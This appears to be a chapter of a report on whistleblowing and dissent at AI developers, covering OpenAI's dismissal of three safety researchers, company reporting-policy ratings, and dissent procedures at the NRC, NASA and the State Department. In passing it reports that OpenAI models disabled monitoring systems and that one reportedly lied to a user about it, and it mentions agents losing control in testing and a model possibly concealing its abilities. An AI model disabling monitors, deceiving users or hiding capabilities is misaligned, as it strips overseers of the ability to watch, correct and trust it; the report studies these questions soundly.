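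OpenAI began looking for the source of the article. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked Balesni for their Signal chats. They found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any outside the company.

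Each researcher reports a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and left it in place after she asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

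Korbak says OpenAI gave its reason only verbally and did not specify what he had said to METR or when. OpenAI's public statements are broader. The company first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The Indian Express (2026) printed their note, which does not identify the breach. OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

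OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the executive's email was not itself a problem. That is hard to reconcile with the only reason she says she was given, unless OpenAI objected to something she did with the access.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. The simultaneous meetings are weaker evidence than he suggests. One investigation can find different breaches by different people, and a company that suspects a leak has an obvious reason to meet the suspects at the same time, so that none can warn the others. OpenAI also had grounds to take leaks seriously, since authorities had arrested a man weeks earlier on suspicion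 of bugging its meeting rooms. Anthropic, which was giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, told its employees not to share model architectures with METR staff because the risk of leaks was high.

But the three had campaigned on the same subject as the leaked story, and OpenAI has not shown that any of them leaked it. Balesni was unsure what to conclude, but said part of him hoped the explanation was a badly run investigation, along with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. The disappearing messages made this harder to resolve, since they might have supported either the researchers' account or OpenAI's. Korbak says using disappearing messages is basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

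The researchers in this dispute believed that a model architecture, one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets, was dangerous. An employee in that position who describes the danger to outsiders in more than general terms risks disclosing the secret. The company can then discipline her for mishandling information without addressing her judgment of the risk.

### The letter of 8 October

A week after losing their jobs, the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and other bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety assessors inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also asked the company to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting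 lines now are".

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers denied being The Information's source and said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives. That claim should be possible to check, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or denied it.

The committee was a sensible choice of recipient. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, explains that when California and Delaware allowed it, they required the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. Reduced profits would therefore not be a proper reason for a director to reject the researchers' recommendation on monitoring. But this duty does not entitle an employee to a reply, and OpenAI's published replies came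 from its research leaders, not the committee.

In a memo to staff, one of those leaders "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. The public note was more specific, saying that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". The researchers wanted a stricter rule, writing that OpenAI and other developers should not make changes that further reduce monitorability as long as they depend on it for safety. OpenAI can support an industry-wide commitment and still use more opaque designs until its competitors agree to stop. Its position may be defensible if a company that holds back alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, but it leaves the researchers' objection to OpenAI's own conduct largely unanswered.

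### Did anyone use the Raising Concerns Policy?

There is no public evidence that the researchers took their concerns to Compliance or the Integrity Line. The Wall Street Journal describes Slack messages, a written proposal, and conversations with a board member and a senior executive, but its reporting and OpenAI's statements don't mention either channel. One of the researchers may still have filed a concern confidentially.

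The employees' approach was still close to what OpenAI's January 2026 policy recommends for a safety concern, which is discussing it with colleagues first. They also reached more senior people than many formal reports would. A compliance team would normally check whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. Here the chief scientist had seen Greenblatt's proposal and publicly expressed the same worry, so a formal review could easily have ended there.

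Filing a concern might also have helped them by creating a dated record. If Balesni had sent his proposal to Compliance in August, OpenAI would have known before the leak investigation that he was raising a safety concern under a policy that forbids retaliation. An employee who talks to colleagues, as OpenAI encourages, may later have trouble proving which conversations counted as raising a concern. The policy also doesn't list independent researchers among the outsiders staff may report to, so Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt depended on the separate permission he says he had.

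The three do not appear to have sued OpenAI by early December 2026. If they sued, SB 53 would be an obvious basis, since safety researchers at a frontier developer are probably covered employees. If they showed that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI could not defend itself by citing an unspecified breach of trust. But they could have difficulty showing this, because the law covers reports to an executive with authority over the employee but not reports to METR or Greenblatt. A court might also decide that a less readable model is not a "specific and substantial danger", because something else has to go wrong before anyone gets hurt.

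### After the dismissals

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with outside assessors. OpenAI had not done so by the end of October, when it said it had run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

Their other prediction, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to test. Korbak says current employees have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute, but employees who feel that way are unlikely to say so under their own names. Understanding AI points out that OpenAI's assurances can do little to calm them, because a company that had retaliated would give the same assurances. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have legal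 and ethical reasons for withholding the details. He suggests that clear rules on outside contact would be an early test of its intentions.

OpenAI has also disclosed that its models twice disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one case, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. These incidents make the researchers' general worry about oversight harder to dismiss as speculation. They do not prove the researchers right about recurrent depth, because disabling a monitor is a different problem from writing down less reasoning.

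### A petition and a resignation

Other employees took their concerns about risk outside their companies. In July 2026, staff at several developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to slow AI development through an international effort so that safety research could keep up. Wang signed it and later said it had 1,386 signatories, which she guessed was 8–10% of all employees at frontier laboratories.

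A petition suits a concern about the whole industry, because no single company's compliance office could decide whether every developer is moving too fast, and one company slowing down alone would not remove the danger. A petition also lets employees speak without disclosing secrets, and dismissing hundreds of signatories would hurt an employer far more than dismissing three. However, the letter could give the government little new evidence, and no official has to investigate a petition or reply to it.

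Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly in September, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, which he described as a turning point for him. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, and he accused both companies of playing with people's lives, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *«Καμπανάκι» από πρώην ερευνητές της OpenAI*. He later repeated the warning in testimony. He objected to building such systems at all under current conditions, so a finding that Anthropic had followed its safety framework would not have answered his objection.

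Resigning spared Coxon the risk of dismissal, and Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. But someone who leaves loses access to the evidence and can no longer argue against later decisions from inside the company. After Coxon resigned, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research. His warning may have influenced them, though the petition and METR's report had already put pressure on both companies. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards and accused it of inadequately assessing and managing its models' risks.

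### California's lawsuit

On 16 November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its precautions. It also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The complaint uses their judgment of the risk as background to its claim that OpenAI broke the law.

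OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the suit singles OpenAI out, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the state's allegations.

The Attorney General relies partly on public nuisance, a legal claim about conduct that harms or endangers the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says OpenAI created such a nuisance by disregarding public safety. The state can argue this without showing that OpenAI broke a specific AI safety rule. If the court accepts the argument, employees elsewhere in California could gain a new way to report dangerous testing. California's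 nuisance law is a statute, so an employee who saw her own company running similar tests could argue that she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation and was therefore protected by section 1102.5.

The case also gives covered employees a reason to use SB 53. The state complains that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refuses to give details of all the incidents. An employee who knows about one of them and reasonably believes it reveals a catastrophic danger can report it directly to the Attorney General.

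## Surveys, ratings and counts of reports

Newspapers report disputes that end in dismissals, but few figures show how typical these disputes are. The most detailed figures are ratings of the wording of company policies. No major developer has published the number of concerns its employees raise. The retaliation statistics that campaigners cite come from a different field, reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

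### How the AI Safety Index rates policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated the reporting policies of seven companies in summer 2025 and nine in July 2026. Part of the evidence comes from a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves, which includes 16 questions on whistleblowing. In the form, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the institute tells companies to choose the answer that best fits their current practices and lets them skip questions. It publishes the answers but says it cannot verify them. Five of the nine companies replied in 2026, and two of those, Google DeepMind and Z.ai, said only that their whistleblowing answers had not changed since the year before.

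The institute also rates each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features. It took most of them from general standards such as ISO 37002, an international guideline on whistleblowing systems, and added four about AI. A company gets 0 for any feature on which the institute has no information. The overall score is the average of five categories, so the four AI features together count as much as the eight on reporting channels. AIWI supported this research, so its own assessments and the index are not fully independent of each other.

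The table's last column gives each company's latest answer when the institute asked whether the company's policy explicitly covers safety concerns that may not involve a violation.

| Company | Overall, summer 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | AI items, summer 2025 | AI items, summer 2026 | Covers concerns without a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 10 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 9 | Yes |
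| OpenAI | 3.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 2.4 | 4.7 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 6 | 0 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.5 | Not rated | 0 | No answer |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 | Not rated | 0 | No answer |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No answer |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No answer |

For comparison, the Future of Life Institute gave ISO 37002 itself 8.35 in 2025, leaving out the AI items.

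Much of the improvement reflects greater disclosure. Google DeepMind's score more than tripled although it published no new policy. The institute's summer 2025 release included no answers from the company, but the company completed the next questionnaire, and the institute relied on those answers in 2026. Anthropic's score more than doubled after it published its noncompliance policy. Employees at either company may have had the same protections before these disclosures.

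The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave Google 10 on each of the four AI items in 2026 but printed their average as 9. With the correct average of 10, Google's overall score would be about 5.8, ahead of Anthropic's.

Some scores are also hard to reconcile with the evidence behind them. In winter 2025, according to answers published by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ticked a box saying that they broadly protect disclosures to outsiders when internal channels fail. In 2026 they scored 0, 5 and 10 respectively for protecting disclosures to the media. The box also covers regulators, so ticking it doesn't prove that a company protects disclosures to journalists. Perhaps the institute checked Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers against their published policies but had no published policy to check Google's against. If so, Google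 benefited from keeping its policy private.

Changes in a company's score also don't always reflect changes in what it did. OpenAI's score for two-way anonymous reporting fell from 10 to 0 between the two summers, though it still runs an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's score for measuring how well its system works fell from 7 to 0, even though it had publicly committed to monitoring the system in the meantime. The institute may have become stricter.

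### Do any of the items isolate risk judgments?

The questionnaire gives companies one box for breaches of their public safety framework and another for credible safety concerns that involve no violation, such as loss of control over a model. Other boxes cover breaches of law, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading communications about AI. The 29-item rating does not separate risk judgments from violations of a safety framework.

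In 2026 Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in ticking the box for concerns without a violation. But in its 2026 answers, Anthropic described its private whistleblowing policy as covering potential violations of law, company policies and "our standards". A concern about risk alone fits that description only if the standards are broad. Meta said it was developing a procedure for reports of noncompliance with its framework and of any "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from catastrophic risk. That wording is close to California's SB 53 and suggests a much higher threshold than the box Meta ticked.

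xAI's answers show how unstable self-reporting can be. In summer 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covered safety concerns without a violation, though not breaches of its own framework. By winter it claimed to cover only breaches of law. Over the same months it went from saying that staff could not report anonymously to saying that they could, and from requiring management approval for investigations to requiring none. Either xAI rewrote its policy in half a year, or different people filled in the form and read the policy differently. It did not return the 2026 questionnaire.

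The four AI items in the rating ask whether a policy protects people who report:

- violations of safety frameworks, public safety commitments or internal safety policies;
- AI risks to outside AI safety bodies and regulators;
- deception of evaluators, regulators or the public, suppressed test results, or inadequate disclosure of risk;
- inadequate risk management or cybersecurity, including pressure to deploy a model "despite concerning levels of risk".

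The last item comes closest to covering judgments about risk. An evaluator who thinks her company is releasing a dangerous model could call its risk management inadequate. But a policy could also earn the points by covering only failures to follow a required procedure. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all scored 10 on it.

This makes the category a poor guide for an employee who wants to report a danger without alleging a violation. Anthropic scored 10 for the category in 2026, although the document the institute cites for that score covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI scored 6, although its policy has a separate procedure for safety concerns that allege no violation. It lost points on other worthwhile protections, those covering reports to outside safety bodies and deception.

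OpenAI also received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, although its deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct.

### What employees know and fear

A good policy does little for employees who have never heard of it or are afraid to use it, so the institute tries to measure reporting culture with a separate indicator. Its standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible retaliation cases in the past two years. The institute cites no such survey from any of the nine companies, and none of them appears to have published one.

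A company could meet the 70% standard and still have a serious problem. Suppose it employs 5,000 people and 200 of them work on safety. If all 200 were afraid to speak and everyone else felt free to, 96% of the staff would agree with the statement. Detecting the problem would require separate survey results for the safety teams, at least where they are large enough to protect anonymity.

The institute has no survey data, so it relies largely on press reports and court cases, which can at least show where a company's practice differs from its policy. Meta's policy scored 4.7, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The method reveals less about companies that get little press coverage. The institute found no reported incidents at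 DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about whether that counted in their favour. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, four months before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

Many of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using an official channel would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal, which is the kind of retaliation that is hardest to prove. The interviews help identify what people fear, but they can't show how many employees share those fears. AIWI does not present the interviewees as a random sample, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried or unusually well informed.

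### Counts of reports

All nine companies scored 0 in 2026 for measuring the effectiveness of their reporting systems. The institute was looking for regular figures on outcomes, speed of investigation, appeals, anonymous reports, retaliation and the satisfaction of people who reported. It names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are highly transparent about their systems. The institute gives 0 whenever it finds no information, so a developer that scored 0 may still collect such figures.

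The closest thing to a published count is the usage information that Anthropic informally gave METR. AIWI mentions this information but gives no number, so outsiders can't tell whether the channel had received no reports or fifty. Even the exact figure would be of little use for understanding risk judgments if it came from the noncompliance channel.

In 2026 Anthropic told the institute that it had added a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible breaches. This could help employees who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. It could also make the number of reports harder to interpret, because a question that a colleague answers the same day might never become a report.

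### Two percentages about retaliation

AIWI cites two general statistics to argue for better internal channels. It says that 75% of successful whistleblowers to the SEC in 2021 had first reported internally, and that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally. AIWI links the second figure to a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit led by the lawyer Stephen Kohn, to be very cautious about using internal channels.

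The source of the 95% is less clear than that of the 75%. Elsewhere, AIWI takes a figure of more than 90% from Kohn and colleagues, but that figure covers federal whistleblower laws generally, not just the SEC's cases, so the 95% may come from a different count. AIWI doesn't say how many cases either figure is based on.

Combining the 75% and the 95% into a measure of risk is valid only if both describe the same group of whistleblowers. In that case, those who report internally first would be 75% of whistleblowers but 95% of those who suffer retaliation, which is over-representation by a factor of 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. The other 25% would make up only 5% of the retaliation cases, a factor of 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. Dividing the first factor by the second gives about 6.3, so whistleblowers who report internally first would be more than six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the others.

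The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation is invalid because the two percentages describe different populations. The 75% is a share of successful SEC whistleblowers. It leaves out employees whose managers fixed the problem and those who complained internally and then gave up. An employee who lost her job after complaining to her manager might be counted among the retaliation cases but not among the successful SEC whistleblowers.

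The calculation requires the share of all whistleblowers who report internally first. If the 95% is held fixed, a small change in that share greatly changes the result.

| Share of all whistleblowers who report internally first | Implied risk compared with other whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times |
| 90% | 2.1 times |
| 95% | The same |
| 98% | 0.4 times |

The true share is probably above 75%, because the people missing from the SEC's figure mostly reported internally. So 6.3 is probably too high. Internal reporting could still be the riskier choice, because a company can't easily punish an employee for a confidential report to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report.

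It's also unclear how far this applies to risk judgments. The SEC enforces securities law, so its successful whistleblowers have reported violations. An employee who only calls a release unwise doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, so her managers might be less hostile. But in California she may also have less legal protection, so her employer would risk less by dismissing her. AIWI predicts that AI employees will report internally at least as often as the SEC's whistleblowers did, which is plausible given how little regulators know about unreleased models.

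### The missing measurement

No developer has published how many concerns about permitted conduct its employees raise in a year, or how many of those concerns change a decision. An outsider would need both numbers to tell whether the reporting channels work for judgments about risk.

The usual way of counting reports would miss much of this. Suppose the evaluator who thinks her model recognised the biology test persuades a colleague over lunch to repeat it. This is what OpenAI's policy intends, but no reporting channel has recorded her concern. If she files a report instead, and an investigator finds that nobody broke a rule, the company may log her concern as unsubstantiated even though it repeated the test because of her. The company would need to record which decision she objected to, whether she got an answer before it acted, and whether anything changed.

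These counts would still be ambiguous. If employees raised 40 such concerns and 4 changed a decision, the company might be ignoring good objections, or most of the objections might have been weak. If the number of concerns rose from 40 to 80, the models might have become more dangerous, or staff might have begun to trust the channel. Someone independent would have to read a sample of the concerns to tell which explanation was right.

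Large developers in California could already produce part of a count of reports, because SB 53 requires them to share reports from their anonymous channel with officers and directors every quarter. But that channel is for violations of the statute and catastrophic dangers, so the count might omit concerns about smaller dangers.

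## Formal dissent in nuclear power, spaceflight and diplomacy

Some public institutions have long had procedures for staff who think a decision is wrong but don't accuse anyone of misconduct. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has an especially detailed one, and NASA and the State Department have their own. Staff who use these procedures are entitled to an answer from someone senior, but they often fail to change the decision. At the NRC, a sizeable minority expect to suffer for using the procedure.

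### Disagreeing with the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles formal dissent through its Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme. The programme's directive (NRC, 2023) defines a DPO as a position that differs from an established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission. An engineer who thinks the agency has accepted too low an estimate of flooding at a plant can file one even if the plant complies with every rule. The programme excludes allegations of fraud, abuse and misconduct, which the NRC refers to its Inspector General. An earlier directive (NRC, 2015) described a DPO as a "conscientious expression of a judgment or position", which is close to what an AI evaluator offers when she says that a permitted release is dangerous.

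An employee can file a differing professional opinion (DPO) only after the agency has taken the position she disputes. If the document is still a draft, she uses a related procedure called non-concurrence. An evaluator at an AI company who wanted to stop a release would therefore need something like non-concurrence, since a DPO would begin only after the company had made its decision.

An employee who wants to file a differing professional opinion (DPO) must normally discuss the problem with managers first. If that fails, she fills in a form that explains the agency's position, her own view, her alternatives, and what could happen if the agency ignores her. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity. The programme does not accept fully anonymous submissions, but she can keep her name from everyone except a manager who agrees to submit the form for her. Employees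 may work on a DPO during paid working hours.

The programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement check that the submission qualifies. The manager may bring the employee and the decision-maker together to seek a quick settlement. If they can't agree, the case goes to a panel, normally of three people. One member comes from a list the employee may supply, and the chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office. No member should have authority over the employee, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position.

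The NRC panel and the dissenting employee first agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a question she didn't ask. Her qualifications and motives should play no part in the review. The panel can interview people, examine records and bring in outside experts. OpenAI reviews a safety concern by checking whether the right people made the decision with enough information, whereas an NRC panel examines the disagreement itself.

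The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and must give written reasons that an independent reader could follow. So even if the panel agrees with an employee, the manager whose office she criticised can still reject her view.

These were the agency's targets in 2023:

| Stage | Business days |
|---|---|
| Check that the submission qualifies | 10 |
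| Attempt a quick settlement | 10 |
| Appoint the panel | 10 |
| Panel reports | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

She then has 15 business days to appeal, and the agency aims to decide the appeal within 77 business days. Appeals go to the agency's top staff official, the executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if her office reports directly to them. Contractors can file a DPO but cannot appeal.

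Filing a DPO does not suspend the disputed decision. Managers must act as appropriate if the DPO appears to raise an immediate danger to the public, but otherwise the employee must carry out work based on the decision. If staff send the commissioners a document associated with a DPO, they must attach the case file. The NRC posts closed cases on its internal website. Members of the public can see a case file if management agrees to release it, or may obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act.

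### An inspector and three faults

Michael Peck used both procedures over Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast where he had been the NRC's senior resident inspector. New research suggested that three nearby faults could shake the plant more strongly than its licence allowed for. Peck thought the operator should show that its safety equipment could withstand the shaking, or shut the reactors down. He objected to an inspection report through non-concurrence in 2012, and in July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion, DPO-2013-002.

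A panel reviewed his argument, and in May 2014 the head of the reactor regulation office rejected it. Peck appealed. The Associated Press published his criticisms in August, while the appeal was pending, and in September the executive director, Mark Satorius, rejected the appeal. The agency's main reason was that an earlier analysis of the plant for an earthquake on a larger fault, the Hosgri, covered the shaking expected from the other three. The NRC then released the file.

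The process took about 14 months, and the reactors kept running. Peck got two reasoned answers from people who understood the subject, which is more than most AI developers promise. The agency may have been right about the faults, so his loss doesn't prove the procedure failed. He was also reporting a violation as well as a danger, since he thought the plant was not meeting the terms of its licence. He could argue both together without accusing a colleague of misconduct.

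Non-concurrence brings a disagreement to decision-makers earlier. In 2026, NRC staff proposed changes to reactor inspections, including the criteria for deciding whether a problem is more than minor. The staff told the commissioners in their paper that someone had filed a non-concurrence about the criteria, so the commissioners knew of the objection before they decided. They approved the revisions anyway, including the criteria, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

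### Faster answers

NRC staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, though the agency makes thousands of decisions. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency has often missed its 135-day target. Congress had told the agency to keep the effects of a dissent in proportion to the safety significance of the issue raised. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), which drew on a workshop with former commissioners, managers and staff, made a similar recommendation.

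In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion to between 11 and 21 business days, and for a non-concurrence from 59 business days to between 11 and 15. It plans to save time by ranking each issue with a safety screening tool, refusing to repeat old reviews, and freeing reviewers from their other work. In two trials of the new non-concurrence procedure, reviewers took an average of 7.5 days.

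Mike King, the executive director, says reviews will be as thorough as before. Two trials are not much evidence for that, and neither involved a DPO. The longest new target for a whole DPO is 21 days, whereas in 2023 the panel alone had 75 days. Some of the old time was surely wasted, because reviewers fitted the work around their usual jobs. But a reviewer who has to repeat a calculation or find an outside expert may need more than a month.

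Dissenters often disagree with the agency about how significant a problem is, which creates another risk in using the screening tool. If the screeners share the assumptions a dissenter disputes, they will give her case a low rank and few resources. An AI developer that ranked concerns by its own estimate of the risk would have the same problem with the evaluator's concern.

### What NRC staff think of the programme

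Utility Dive reported on Renee Pedersen's study of reprisal. Pedersen is a former manager of both procedures. Everyone who answered a 2016 survey of DPO users said they felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. So few people file DPOs that there can't have been many respondents, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Their answers also can't prove that managers punished them. Even with these limits, the results make the programme hard to recommend.

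Staff who have never filed a differing professional opinion (DPO) are wary too. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the agency, cites surveys in which only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a DPO, and 53% thought their colleagues would not use non-concurrence. *Chillin’ at the NRC* (Lochbaum 2015), a post on the group's blog, reported that nearly a fifth of staff expected negative repercussions from filing a DPO. If the 15% and one-fifth figures are both right, fear explains only part of the reluctance. Others may prefer to talk to a supervisor, or may doubt that a DPO would change anything.

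Non-disclosure agreements were a problem at the NRC, as they were at OpenAI. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) found that the agency had no policy to ensure that its agreements included the wording federal law requires to preserve employees' right to report wrongdoing. As a result, some employees did not know their rights, and the auditors thought this might have discouraged disclosures.

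The NRC's Inspector General audited the agency's dissent programme in 2000. A panel of managers and a union representative then reviewed it (NRC, *2002 Special Review Panel Report*, 2002), and the NRC rewrote the programme's directive in 2004 in response to the audit and the review. The Inspector General also pays an outside firm to survey the whole workforce about safety culture. In 2015, 70% of staff responded, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General.

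### What the NRC expects of private plants

The companies that run reactors are more like AI developers than the NRC is. In a 1996 policy statement, the agency said it expected these companies to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation. Employees do not need to identify a violation to raise a concern.

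Most operators also run an employee concerns programme for workers who don't trust their managers or whose managers haven't resolved their concerns. The programme's staff usually work outside the normal chain of command and can protect a worker's identity, but the operator still employs them. The NRC encourages these programmes but generally doesn't require them. Unlike the NRC's own staff, plant workers have no standard right to a panel or an appeal, but they can take a concern to the NRC at any time.

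In its policy statement, the nuclear regulator asks companies to welcome any safety concern, but workers' legal protection is narrower. The Energy Reorganization Act mainly protects those who report alleged violations of nuclear safety law, refuse to take part in them, or testify about them. Nuclear rules are so extensive that a worker can often connect a danger to one of them, which would be harder for an AI evaluator.

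The NRC can put pressure on companies that ignore its expectations. After years of complaints about retaliation at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, it ordered the owner in October 1996 to draw up a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent organisation to oversee the plan. The reactors were already shut down, and the owner needed the NRC's permission to restart them. The first did not restart until 1998. An idle reactor costs a great deal of money, so the owner had a strong reason to convince the overseers.

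Workers in the nuclear industry still allege retaliation. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that NRC investigations into alleged retaliation rose in the 2025 fiscal year but stayed well below their pre-pandemic level. The increase is hard to interpret, as changes in complaint counts always are.

### NASA after Challenger and Columbia

NASA created its current dissent procedure after two accidents in which engineers had been worried beforehand. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather might stop rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. A presidential commission found that NASA's most senior launch officials had not known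 about the engineers' original recommendation.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to look for damage, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return, and again all seven people on board died. The investigating board found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The engineers could not prove the danger without the images. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding its ability is in much the same position if her managers won't approve another test.

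The board recommended an independent authority over technical requirements, funded separately from the shuttle programme. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health that report separately from project management. An engineer who objects to a decision can therefore turn to someone who is not responsible for the project's budget or schedule.

Under NASA's project management rules, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. Formal dissent is for decisions that the team member thinks are against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. Both sides set out the facts and their positions together, usually in writing, and present them to the next level of management. The dissenter is told the outcome and can keep appealing, up to NASA's Administrator.

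Senior NASA officials used their right to object before the space shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned some foam on the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. He accepted a risk to the vehicle, but reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor did not contest the decision further, partly because they accepted his argument about the crew.

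Discovery landed safely, though one safe flight doesn't show that the two men were wrong. The process had improved since 1986, because the person making the decision heard the objection directly and had to explain why he disagreed. But Scolese and O'Connor were among the most senior people in the agency, so their experience is weak evidence of whether a junior engineer would dare to object.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

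The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many diplomats opposed the Vietnam War and felt that their superiors were not listening. Diplomats can use it to criticise substantive foreign policy, but not for ordinary personnel complaints or allegations of fraud. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State, receives each message and passes it to the department's leaders. Under the rules in force in 2021, the staff was supposed to acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbade reprisals but provided no formal appeal.

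One of the first dissent messages came from the American consulate in Dhaka in April 1971. Twenty officials condemned their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killing of civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Archer Blood, the consul general, endorsed their message. President Nixon did not change course, and the State Department recalled Blood from his post.

Later dissenters often failed to change policy as well. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. In 2017, about a thousand people signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. His spokesman said they should accept the programme or leave. The administration later narrowed the ban, but only after courts had blocked it, so the diplomats deserve little of the credit.

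The most useful case for judging the duty to reply is a message sent by 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul on 13 July 2021. They warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the State Department to speed up evacuations. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later told Congress that he had read the message, replied to it and taken some of its points into account. Kabul fell on 15 August. A reply sent on the normal schedule of 30 working days would have arrived about a week later.

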